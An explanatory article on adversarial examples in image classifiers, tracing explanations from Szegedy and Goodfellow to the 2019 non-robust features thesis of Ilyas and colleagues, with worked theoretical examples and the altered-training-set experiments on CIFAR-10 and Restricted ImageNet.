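# Non-robust features and the explanation of adversarial examples

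## What adversarial examples are and how they were explained before 2019

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, but gives it a different label, often with high confidence, once someone adds a faint layer of what looks like static. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2013, and researchers have argued about the cause ever since. From 2019 the argument has centred on non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that help to predict the correct label but that a tiny change to the image can erase or reverse.

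### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and returns one label from a fixed set. In a neural network, the numbers pass through a series of simple layers whose behaviour depends on adjustable weights. The last layer produces a score for every label, and the network returns the label with the highest score.

Training uses images that people have labelled. A loss function measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images. As Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, the goal is low loss over the whole distribution the images come from, of which the training images are only a sample. Developers therefore hold some labelled images back from training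 and report accuracy on those. The procedure does not specify which patterns the network should use. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as the ears do, the loss is the same whichever one the network uses.

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton described in a 2009 report. Its ten classes include airplane, deer, frog, ship and truck. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Two other datasets that come up often are MNIST, which holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a much larger set of full-size photographs.

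### Budgets, attacks and defences

To define a slight change, researchers write the altured image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ the perturbation, and require the size of δ to stay below a limit ε, the perturbation budget. They usually measure size in one of two norms. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by 0.01, the perturbation has an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 0.55. Both norms are crude approximations of human perception. For example, changing one corner pixel gives the same L-infinity size as changing every pixel by the same amount.

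Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks tolerate random noise of large variance, yet for virtually any image some tiny, deliberately chosen perturbation changes the network's answer. Attackers find this perturbation using the gradient, which is also used to train the network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

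The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the image.
3. Take a small step of size α that raises the loss. Under L-infinity, each number moves up or down by α according to the sign of its gradient. Under L2, the whole image moves a distance α along the gradient.
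4. Project back into the budget. Under L-infinity, clip each number to within ε of its original value. Under L2, shrink the perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer. Clip again so that every pixel keeps a legal brightness.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, or until the label changes.

For L-infinity, one round is x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient from step 2 and Π is the projection in step 4.

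In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, say "frog", and takes steps that lower the loss for "frog" instead of raising the loss for the true class. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) traces the repeated and targeted versions of the gradient attack to 2016 work by Kurakin and colleagues. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, points out that PGD is not guaranteed to find the closest error, which is NP-hard to find in general. So when PGD fails against a model, the model may still make errors near the input.

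Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an image perturbed to fool one model often fools another trained separately. An attacker can therefore build an example on their own network and use it against a model they have never inspected.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed images in place of, or alongside, clean ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

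min over weights of E[ max over allowed perturbations of loss ]

PGD repeats the inner maximisation as the weights change. The defence is partly effective. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified about 87% of clean test images but only 47% of attacked ones, then the best published result. It resisted the attack almost perfectly on the training images.

### Four explanations from 2014 to 2018

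Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, mostly by analogy, that adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, as rational numbers are scattered among the reals. A random test image would then almost never land in a pocket, even though one would always be close by. The four accounts below replaced this explanation. They have since been superseded too, though later writers still draw on parts of them.

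Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because models are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect therefore grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, ε = 0.01 changes the total by about 31 times the average weight size. Designers make neural networks behave almost linearly because such networks are easy to train, so the argument should apply to them too. As evidence, the paper offered a one-step attack that is exactly optimal against a linear model. The attack made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.25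 and another misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 0.1.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) identified a flaw in this argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The score of the unperturbed image also grows with n, so the ratio between it and the change caused by the perturbation stays constant. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, a linear classifier became no easier to fool. They also built two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is plain black in one class and plain white in the other. Pushing an image across the boundary turns its right half grey and then the opposite colour, so the image visibly changes class. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the premise that networks behave linearly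 around an image. It found that real images and their one-step adversarial versions lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

Schmidt and colleagues proposed that adversarial vulnerability comes from a shortage of training data. In their model, each of two classes is a cloud of points in d dimensions around its own centre, with the spread set so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% error. To learn a classifier that resists L-infinity perturbations of a fixed size, any learning method needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor (√d is about 55 for d = 3,072). A classifier learned from one example is vulnerable because its weights are that example multiplied by its label, so they contain the true class pattern plus a lot of noise. The noise mostly cancels on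 ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that aligns with it. The gap between training and test robustness on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this explanation, but this two-cloud model cannot establish how many photographs would be enough.

Gilmer and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but PGD, restricted to moving along the sphere, still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They then proved that such nearby errors have little to do with neural networks. Almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any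 given equator, so even a small region of error is close to nearly every point on the sphere. For any classifier with an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error cannot be much more than 0.1, and only a lower error rate would allow a larger distance.

The paper also showed that, for the real images in MNIST, geometry does not force errors to be as close as they are in practice. It constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay, on average, 6.59 away from an image in L2 distance. An ordinary trained network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

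Tanay and Griffin's own proposal was boundary tilting. Photographs vary a great deal along some directions in the space of possible images and hardly at all along others. A classifier can still sort the actual images as before when its boundary tilts steeply along a direction of low variation, but the tilt brings the boundary very close to all of them. In one example, where the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance along the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. They observed this tilting in linear classifiers trained on handwritten 3s and 7s. As they weakened the penalty that discourages overfitting, the boundary tilted towards low-variance directions and the adversarial perturbations shrank.

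Tanay and Griffin also distinguished two kinds of tilt. Some tilts improve accuracy on new images but make the classifier vulnerable. Others only fit accidents of the training set, and Tanay and Griffin called the resulting perturbations "largely meaningless". Because perturbations against deep networks also look like noise, they guessed that these come from the second kind of tilt, but admitted that nobody knew how to regularise a deep network well enough to find out. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

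### The common assumption, and the trouble with transfer

Most of these accounts assume that the perturbation contains no useful information about the class. On these accounts, an attack that turns "deer" into "frog" moves the image into a region where the network happens to be wrong, and the added pattern has no more to do with frogs than with trucks. On the sphere, the errors may lie anywhere. The attacker exploits noise in the sample when there is too little data, and a direction in which the data barely varies when overfitting has tilted the boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) described the earlier literature as treating adversarial examples as "aberrations".

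Transfer is hard to explain if an adversarial example exploits a quirk of one network's boundary. A second network has no obvious reason to share that quirk, especially if it has a different architecture and was trained on none of the same images. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 against explanations based on overfitting. They noted that separately trained models misclassify the same examples and tend to give them the same wrong label. In one test, they created adversarial examples for a deep network trained on MNIST and ran them through a simple linear classifier. Where both models erred, the linear one chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 87.9% of examples designed to fool just one member, so the quirks did not average out.

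Some of the older accounts could explain transfer. In the data-shortage model, the proof uses a single perturbation per class, and that perturbation transfers between classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and that this classifier's weights stay stable when it is learned from different samples because learning algorithms generalise. This explanation already differs from the view that perturbations are "empty of useful information". If the weights are stable because they capture something real about the classes, a perturbation along them may also carry real information about the classes.

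Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, came close to the non-robust features explanation. They looked for the directions in image space along which a network's decision boundary curves most sharply, and found that moving an image along one of these directions made the network more or less likely to choose a particular class. For example, adding a mild pattern of diamond stripes to almost any CIFAR-10 image changed the network's answer to "frog". When they reduced test images to their components along a fairly small number of these directions, the networks in many cases classified them about as well as before, while the flattest directions contributed almost nothing. Perturbations from several standard attacks were concentrated in the same directions that the networks relied on for accuracy.

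It follows that removing the vulnerable directions should reduce accuracy, and it did. Shrinking ImageNet photographs to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before passing them to the network AlexNet cut the success rate of existing perturbations from 100% to about 42%, but it also cut accuracy from 58% to 48%. The protection was limited, since the same perturbations at ten times the strength, still under 2% of the image's norm, worked 88% of the time. Jetley and colleagues showed that trained networks classify and fail along the same directions, but not that the particular pattern an attacker adds would by itself help to recognise what an image shows.

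That leaves two possibilities, and the debate since 2019 has been about which holds and how often. In the example of the deer now classified as a frog, the added pattern may be more common in ordinary photographs of frogs than in other photographs, though too faint for people to see. A network that responds to it then scores better on held-out images, and making the network ignore it would lower its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that much adversarial vulnerability arises this way, but acknowledged in a footnote that it could have other causes too. Alternatively, the pattern may have no connection with frogs in any ordinary photograph, and the network responds to it anyway. Better training could then in principle remove the response without lowering accuracy. A single perturbation can also mix the two, and *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*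 (2022) suggests that most adversarial examples fall between these extremes.

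## The claim that models rely on predictive features people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues start from the fact that training rewards accuracy, regardless of which patterns produce it. They claim that standard image datasets contain non-robust features that predict the label well, and that networks learn to rely on them.

On this view, robustness is a requirement that people add to the task. People want a classifier to give the same label to two images that look the same to them, but the training objective has no term for how an image looks to a person. The earlier accounts based on overfitting or too little data implied that a better-fitted classifier would also be harder to fool. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a classifier could make the best possible use of unlimited data and still be easy to fool.

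### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal version uses a task with two classes and writes the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. Every feature is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Below, E means the average over the data, and δ ranges over the perturbations within the budget.

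- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. In other words, its value tends to have the same sign as the label. If the correlation is negative, −f is useful instead.
- A useful feature is robust if E[inf over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. The infimum ("inf") is the lowest value an attacker can force on that image, so the feature must still predict the label after the worst allowed perturbation of every image.
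- A feature is non-robust if it is useful but fails the robustness test for every γ ≥ 0. The attacker can then push its correlation with the label below zero.

These definitions depend on the data and the budget, so a feature can be robust at one budget and non-robust at a larger one. Human perception affects them only through the budget, which researchers set small enough that a person would not notice the change.

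The definitions are also very broad, and critics have objected that if any function counts as a feature, the claim excludes nothing. More narrowly, Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that mixing a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one also produces a "non-robust feature". Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definition is looser than the idea they had in mind.

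In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted vote of its features. It computes b + Σ w_f · f(x), where w_f is the weight on feature f and b is a constant, and returns the sign of the result. In a deep network, the features are the values in the second-to-last layer. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

standard loss = −E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))].

If the two classes are equally common, this equals −Σ w_f · E[y · f(x)]. Each feature enters the loss only through its usefulness, so two equally useful features lower the loss by the same amount per unit of weight, even if one is robust and the other is not. The adversarial loss puts the attacker inside the average:

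adversarial loss = E[max over δ of −y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x + δ))].

In adversarial training, a feature that the attacker can reverse may raise the loss, and reducing its weight can then lower the loss. The attacker must choose a single perturbation δ against all the features together and may not be able to reverse every feature at once. The paper therefore describes adversarial training as preventing the classifier from learning a non-robust combination of features.

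### One strong signal and many weak ones

An example from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates these definitions. The first coordinate of each input equals the label y with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates follows a normal distribution with mean η·y and variance 1, where η is small. Suppose p = 0.9, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.06.

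The first coordinate has usefulness 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. The attacker can lower this to 0.74 but cannot change the coordinate's sign. Each weak coordinate predicts little alone, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging 10,000 independent weak coordinates shrinks the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03y, which is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Over both classes, the average has a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.01²), or about 0.032, so after rescaling its usefulness is 0.03/0.032, or about 0.95.

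The attacker subtracts 0.06y from every weak coordinate, which moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. This change is only 6% of a coordinate's standard deviation.

| Feature | Usefulness | Accuracy alone | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.80 | 90% | 0.74 | 90% |
| Average of the 10,000 weak coordinates | 0.95 | 99.9% | −0.95 | 0.1% |

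Goh gives a general formula for features of this kind, which are weighted sums of the input:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖* / s

The vector a holds the weights, s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, and ‖a‖* is the most a perturbation of size 1 can change the sum. In this example ‖a‖* is 1 for both features. The attack therefore shifts the first coordinate by 0.06/1 = 0.06 standard deviations and the average by 0.06/0.032, or about 1.9. The average is fragile because it varies so little across the data.

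If the two features have positive weights w₁ and w₂, the standard loss is −(0.80w₁ + 0.95w₂), which falls fastest as w₂ grows. The adversarial loss is −(0.74w₁ − 0.95w₂), so any weight w₂ on the average raises it.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If the attacker's budget is at least 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ (δ is now an error rate) has accuracy under attack of at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, 99% clean accuracy allows at most 9% under attack. The bound holds because the weak coordinates of an attacked +1 input can have the same distribution as those of a clean −1 input. The first coordinate is +1 in 90% of attacked +1 inputs, and also in the 10% of clean −1 inputs where it happens to be wrong. A classifier has to treat these two cases alike, so avoiding one error on clean inputs can cause nine on attacked ones.

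More data would not help, because even the most accurate classifier possible for this distribution is non-robust. A different training objective does change the result. For a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% accuracy under attack, provided that p is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√d (0.04 in this example). Adversarial training gives accuracy p both with and without an attack, for any budget below 1.

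One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust, so accuracy and robustness cannot conflict for images in general. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score below models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use non-robust features that people ignore. They added that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists for some dataset, current models may get their accuracy from non-robust features.

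Some real data behave like the theoretical model. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, while an adversarially trained one gives no weight to pixels whose correlation is below some threshold. Training an ordinary classifier on only the well-correlated pixels also made it robust, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. In a separate comparison, adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but lower clean accuracy when there were more. A shortage of data alone would not easily explain this reversal.

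Goh looked for non-robust features in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. He split the images into standard linear components and found that no single component was both useful and non-robust. When he added the non-robust components together, each with the sign that matched the label, the sum was both. This sum combines weak signals in the same way as the Tsipras model, although linear features are much simpler than the ones a deep network learns.

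### Two clouds of points and two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues built a second model to study the geometry. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. The two clouds have opposite centres, μ* and −μ*, and share a covariance matrix Σ*, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. The learner estimates the centre μ and covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed points most probable. It then classifies a new point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

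Suppose two classes have independent Gaussian coordinates with means ±(1, 0.1) and variances (1, 0.01). In each coordinate the mean is one standard deviation from zero, so each alone gives 84% accuracy, and together they give 92%. The classifier that uses both has weights Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 10). The second coordinate gets ten times the weight because it contains the same information on a tenth of the scale. An attacker who can perturb the input by an L2 distance of 0.2 changes mostly the second coordinate and cuts accuracy to about 50%. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would still be 79% accurate under an attack of the same size.

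The attacker measures a perturbation by its L2 length. The fitted model implies a different metric, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in units of the spread in that direction. A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate has Mahalanobis length 0.1, while the same step along the second has length 1. Ilyas and colleagues proved three theorems about this mismatch.

The first theorem measures vulnerability as the extra loss an attacker can cause when perturbations carry a penalty of strength C on their size. For the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, the extra loss is

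tr[(I + (C·Σ* − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and d is the number of coordinates. The penalty C has to exceed 1 divided by the smallest variance, which is 100 in the example. With C = 200 the extra loss is 3.01, of which the second coordinate contributes 3.00. If the same total variance were split evenly between the two coordinates, the extra loss would be only 0.04. The theorem states that an even split always gives the minimum for a fixed total, since the two measures of distance then agree up to scale.

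This formula contains the variances but not the class means. A coordinate with little spread therefore adds to the extra loss even if it has the same mean in both classes and is useless for telling them apart. The loss in this model measures how improbable a point is as a member of its own class, and an attacker can increase it without changing the predicted label. The theorem thus ties vulnerability more directly to the spread of the data than to useful features. A coordinate's usefulness is reflected in the classifier's weights, Σ⁻¹μ, which are zero for a coordinate whose mean is the same in both classes.

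According to the second theorem, robust training blends the two measures of distance. For small enough budgets, the learner still finds the true centre, but it replaces the true covariance with

Σ_r = ½Σ* + (1/λ)·I + √((1/λ)·Σ* + ¼Σ*²),

where λ falls as the budget ε grows. With a budget of zero, 1/λ is zero and Σ_r equals Σ*. As ε grows, the identity term adds the same amount to every variance, which makes the largest relative difference where the true variance is small. The proof limits the average squared size of the perturbations, not the size of each one, an approximation that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows. In the example, 1/λ = 0.01 corresponds to a budget of about 0.063.

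| | Ordinary fit | Robust fit |
|---|---|---|
| Variances the learner uses | (1, 0.01) | (1.02, 0.026) |
| Classifier weights | (1, 10) | (0.98, 3.8) |
| Clean accuracy | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.063 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Angle between gradient and line joining the class centres | 79° | 70° |

The robust learner treats the second coordinate as noisier than it is and relies on it less. Its accuracy falls by two points on clean data and rises by two points under attack. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust training is best understood as imposing a prior, a preference for some features that does not come from the data.

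The third theorem concerns the last row of the table. The gradient of the classifier's score is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. If the gradient is parallel to the line between the class centres, following it makes a point look more like the other class. For class centres in the least favourable direction, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and this line is 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the largest variance divided by the smallest. Robust training reduces κ, from 100 to about 39 in the example, and so improves the worst-case alignment. Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues had observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks match what people see in an image much better than those of ordinary networks. The guarantee covers only the worst case, and Ilyas and colleagues note that with more than two dimensions the alignment does not have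 to improve for every pair of centres.

In both the Tsipras model and the Gaussian example, making a classifier more robust makes it less accurate, but the thesis can hold without this tradeoff. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset that many classifiers can separate perfectly. Ordinary training on it finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A non-robust feature can therefore predict the label well without being necessary for high accuracy.

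All these models are built to contain non-robust features, so they show only what would happen if photographs had such features too. Ilyas and colleagues relied on experiments with altered training sets for evidence that photographs do.

### Consequences for transfer and for explanations

If non-robust features belong to the data, they could explain why separately trained networks fail on the same images. Two networks trained on different samples of frogs and deer will probably learn many of the same predictive patterns, because both samples contain them. A perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network then reverses it for the other. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted this in their model, where subtracting 0.06y from every weak coordinate works against any classifier that pools those coordinates, even if the attacker knows nothing else about it. Earlier researchers had found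 that different networks are vulnerable in many of the same directions, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest shared non-robust features as the reason.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation of a model's output can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Researchers often explain an image classifier's answer with a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most, and many methods smooth or restrict this picture so that people can read it. If a network's "frog" score depends partly on a faint texture, an accurate explanation has to include that texture, even though it means nothing to the person looking at it. Highlighting only the legs and eyes would make sense to that person but leave out part of what produced the score. Developers would have to change the training so that the model relies on features people can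 recognise, because better explanation methods would not solve the problem.

For the same reason, the paper calls adversarial examples a "human phenomenon". People chose the measure by which the two images count as nearly identical. In the Gaussian example, the second coordinate is fragile only when perturbations are measured by L2 length, because in Mahalanobis distance the two coordinates are equally hard to reverse.

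### Two things the authors did not claim

The paper's title and some of its wording suggest that non-robust features explain all adversarial examples. The introduction calls vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise. In August 2019, three months after the paper appeared, the online journal *Distill* published comments from other researchers and a reply. In the reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) listed two claims they had not meant to make.

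Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs. Their reply distinguishes a classifier that relies on a pattern because the pattern predicts the label from one that is merely sensitive to it. Sensitivity alone can produce adversarial examples, including those that Nakkiran (2019) constructed on purpose in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Engstrom and colleagues maintain only that standard attacks also reverse useful features, so fixing every bug would still leave models vulnerable. This claim is weaker than the sentence in the introduction, and it leaves open how much of the vulnerability comes from each source.

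Engstrom and colleagues also allow that the cause may lie partly in the model. A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that a given model never learns, and they suggest that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the ones that cause adversarial examples. They maintain that the data play some part, because they had produced more robust models by changing only the training set. Their view is compatible with explanations that put more of the cause inside the network. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks pack many features into fewer dimensions.

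## The 2019 experiments with altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues looked for non-robust features in photographs by altering training images. In each experiment, they altered every image in a training set, trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered photographs. The new network never trained on an unaltered photograph, so its accuracy on the test photographs had to come from patterns in the altered images.

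Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10. The main ones also use Restricted ImageNet, which sorts 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Adversarial training on all of ImageNet would have been too difficult and taken too much computation.

### Filtering photographs through a robust network

If vulnerability comes from non-robust features in the data, an ordinary network trained on data without them should be hard to fool. Nobody knows how to list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter, since the features it uses are a reasonable stand-in for the robust ones. The filter was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, trained against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5.

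The robustified dataset (D_R) has one new image for each original. For a photograph of a frog, the procedure is as follows.

1. Pass the frog through the robust network and record its features, which are the activations in the second-to-last layer.
2. Pick another training image at random, ignoring its class. Suppose it shows a truck.
3. Adjust the pixels of the truck image by gradient descent, to bring the robust network's activations close to those for the frog. On CIFAR-10 this takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with every pixel clipped to a legal brightness after each step.
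4. Label the result "frog" and add it to the new training set.

Step 3 minimises ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where x is the frog, x_r is the image under construction, which starts as the truck, and g maps an image to the activations. No perturbation budget limits how far x_r can move from the truck, and the finished images resemble the originals they replace.

The optimisation starts from a random image to make all other features useless. If the robust network ignores a pattern, changing it doesn't help match the activations, so it should stay as it was in the truck. The next frog might start from a ship or a deer. Over the whole dataset, these leftover patterns have no correlation with the labels, so learning them doesn't help a new network predict the labels. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes matching the activations leaves the other features unchanged.

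As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. Each image in the resulting dataset (D_NR) tends to look like its starting image, so a person might see, for example, a truck labeled "frog". They also made a version of each dataset that starts from random noise instead of a photograph. The table gives each network's accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs, without an attack and under L2 attacks of two sizes.

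| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, D_R from photographs | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, D_R from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary, D_NR from photographs | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, D_NR from noise | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0% |

Under attacks of size ε = 0.25, ordinary training on D_R gives about ten times the accuracy of ordinary training on the original images. Rebuilding images from a network's activations evidently offers no protection by itself, since the network trained on the control set, D_NR, is about as accurate on clean photographs but has almost no resistance to attacks. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results with architectures that differed from the filter's, so the new images do not simply encode the filter's weights.

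Engstrom and colleagues use D_R as a counterexample to explanations based on the training procedure alone. In such explanations, the cause might be the ResNet design, the optimisation algorithm, or the use of far more weights than a network needs. The network trained on D_R was trained with all three and is still fairly robust, so none of them makes a network vulnerable regardless of the data.

The new network is only partly robust. At ε = 0.25 its accuracy is 48%, compared with 82.5% for an adversarially trained network. Part of the reason is that the new network's robustness does not fully transfer to real photographs. Under attacks of this size, it correctly classified 77.3% of the robustified images it had trained on, 62.5% of robustified images made from the test set, and 48.3% of the real test photographs. About half of the drop therefore comes from moving to new images, and the other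 half from moving from robustified images to real ones.

The 48% figure held up when Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and when they used another standard attack with a different loss function. Both attacks follow the network's gradients, so a different kind of attack could still lower it.

D_R also cannot show whether the discarded patterns were useful. A robust network may ignore a faint texture that really is more common in frogs, but it may also ignore a pattern unrelated to any class, and the procedure scrambles both. The control is more informative, because a network trained on its images, which look mislabelled to a person, reached 87.7% accuracy on real photographs. Those images must therefore have contained predictive patterns that people do not notice.

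### One dog with the label "cat"

The better-known experiment tested whether an adversarial perturbation itself contains information about the class the attacker is targeting. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples, treating that class as the correct label. The steps for a photograph of a dog are as follows.

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images. This is the source network.
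2. Draw a target class at random for the dog. Suppose it is "cat".
3. Run a targeted PGD attack on the source network, with 100 steps of size 0.1 and an L2 budget of 0.5. The source network now classifies the image as a cat, but a person sees the same dog as before.
4. Label the perturbed image "cat" and put it in the new training set.
5. Do the same for every other training image, with a new random draw each time.
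6. Train a new network from scratch on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

If this budget is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each pixel value changes by about two levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The budget was 3 for Restricted ImageNet, where the images are larger.

A diagram by Ilyas and colleagues shows how the attack changes the dog's features. At first, both the robust and the non-robust features indicate "dog". The attack is too weak to reverse the robust features, so they still indicate "dog" afterwards, but the non-robust ones now indicate "cat", which matches the label.

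This is the random-label dataset (D_rand). The draw in step 2 includes the image's own class, so about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images keep a correct label by chance. Before the attack, knowing that an image shows a dog therefore doesn't help you guess its label. The perturbation connects the image to its label.

Engstrom and colleagues point out that if the perturbation only exploited a quirk of the source network, a new network trained on these images would learn to depend on the same quirk. It would do no better than chance on real photographs.

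The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% by chance, so it had learned something about cats from photographs of dogs, trucks and frogs with a faint pattern added.

### Why shifted labels make a stricter test

Even with random labels, a network might still learn from robust features. An attack that pushes an image towards "cat" may also make its visible, robust features very slightly more cat-like. Those features are otherwise uncorrelated with the random labels, so even a slight change could create a correlation for a network to learn.

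Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with one robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by about 0.1. The label is also +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog".

- With random labels, the average of feature times label is 0 before the attack. The attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned label, so the average rises to 0.1. A network could then learn the visible difference between cats and dogs, the right way round.
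- With the two labels swapped, the average is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. A network that relies on the feature will learn it the wrong way round and misclassify real photographs.

The shifted-label dataset (D_det) extends the swap to all classes. An attack pushes each image towards the next class in the dataset's fixed order, and the image then gets that class's label. In CIFAR-10, three consecutive classes are "deer", "dog" and "frog", so the dog in the earlier example gets the label "frog", and all the images labelled "dog" show deer.

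A new network can fit these images in two ways, and the training labels favour neither. It can rely on what is visible and learn that things shaped like dogs are "frogs", which would give it an accuracy near zero on the real test set. Or it can rely on the added patterns, which would lead it to call a real dog "dog" if the patterns added to images labelled "dog" also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs.

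| | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Trained on D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Trained on D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing evenly among the classes | 10% | 11% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 10% | about 58% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on D_det reached 43.7% accuracy, more than four times chance, although every visible feature in its training set was paired with the wrong label. In *Are All Features Created Equal?*, Mądry describes a simpler version with two classes, in which a network trained on dogs labeled "cat" and cats labeled "dog" was 78% accurate at telling real dogs from real cats. Chance is 50%, and a network that relied on appearance would score well below that.

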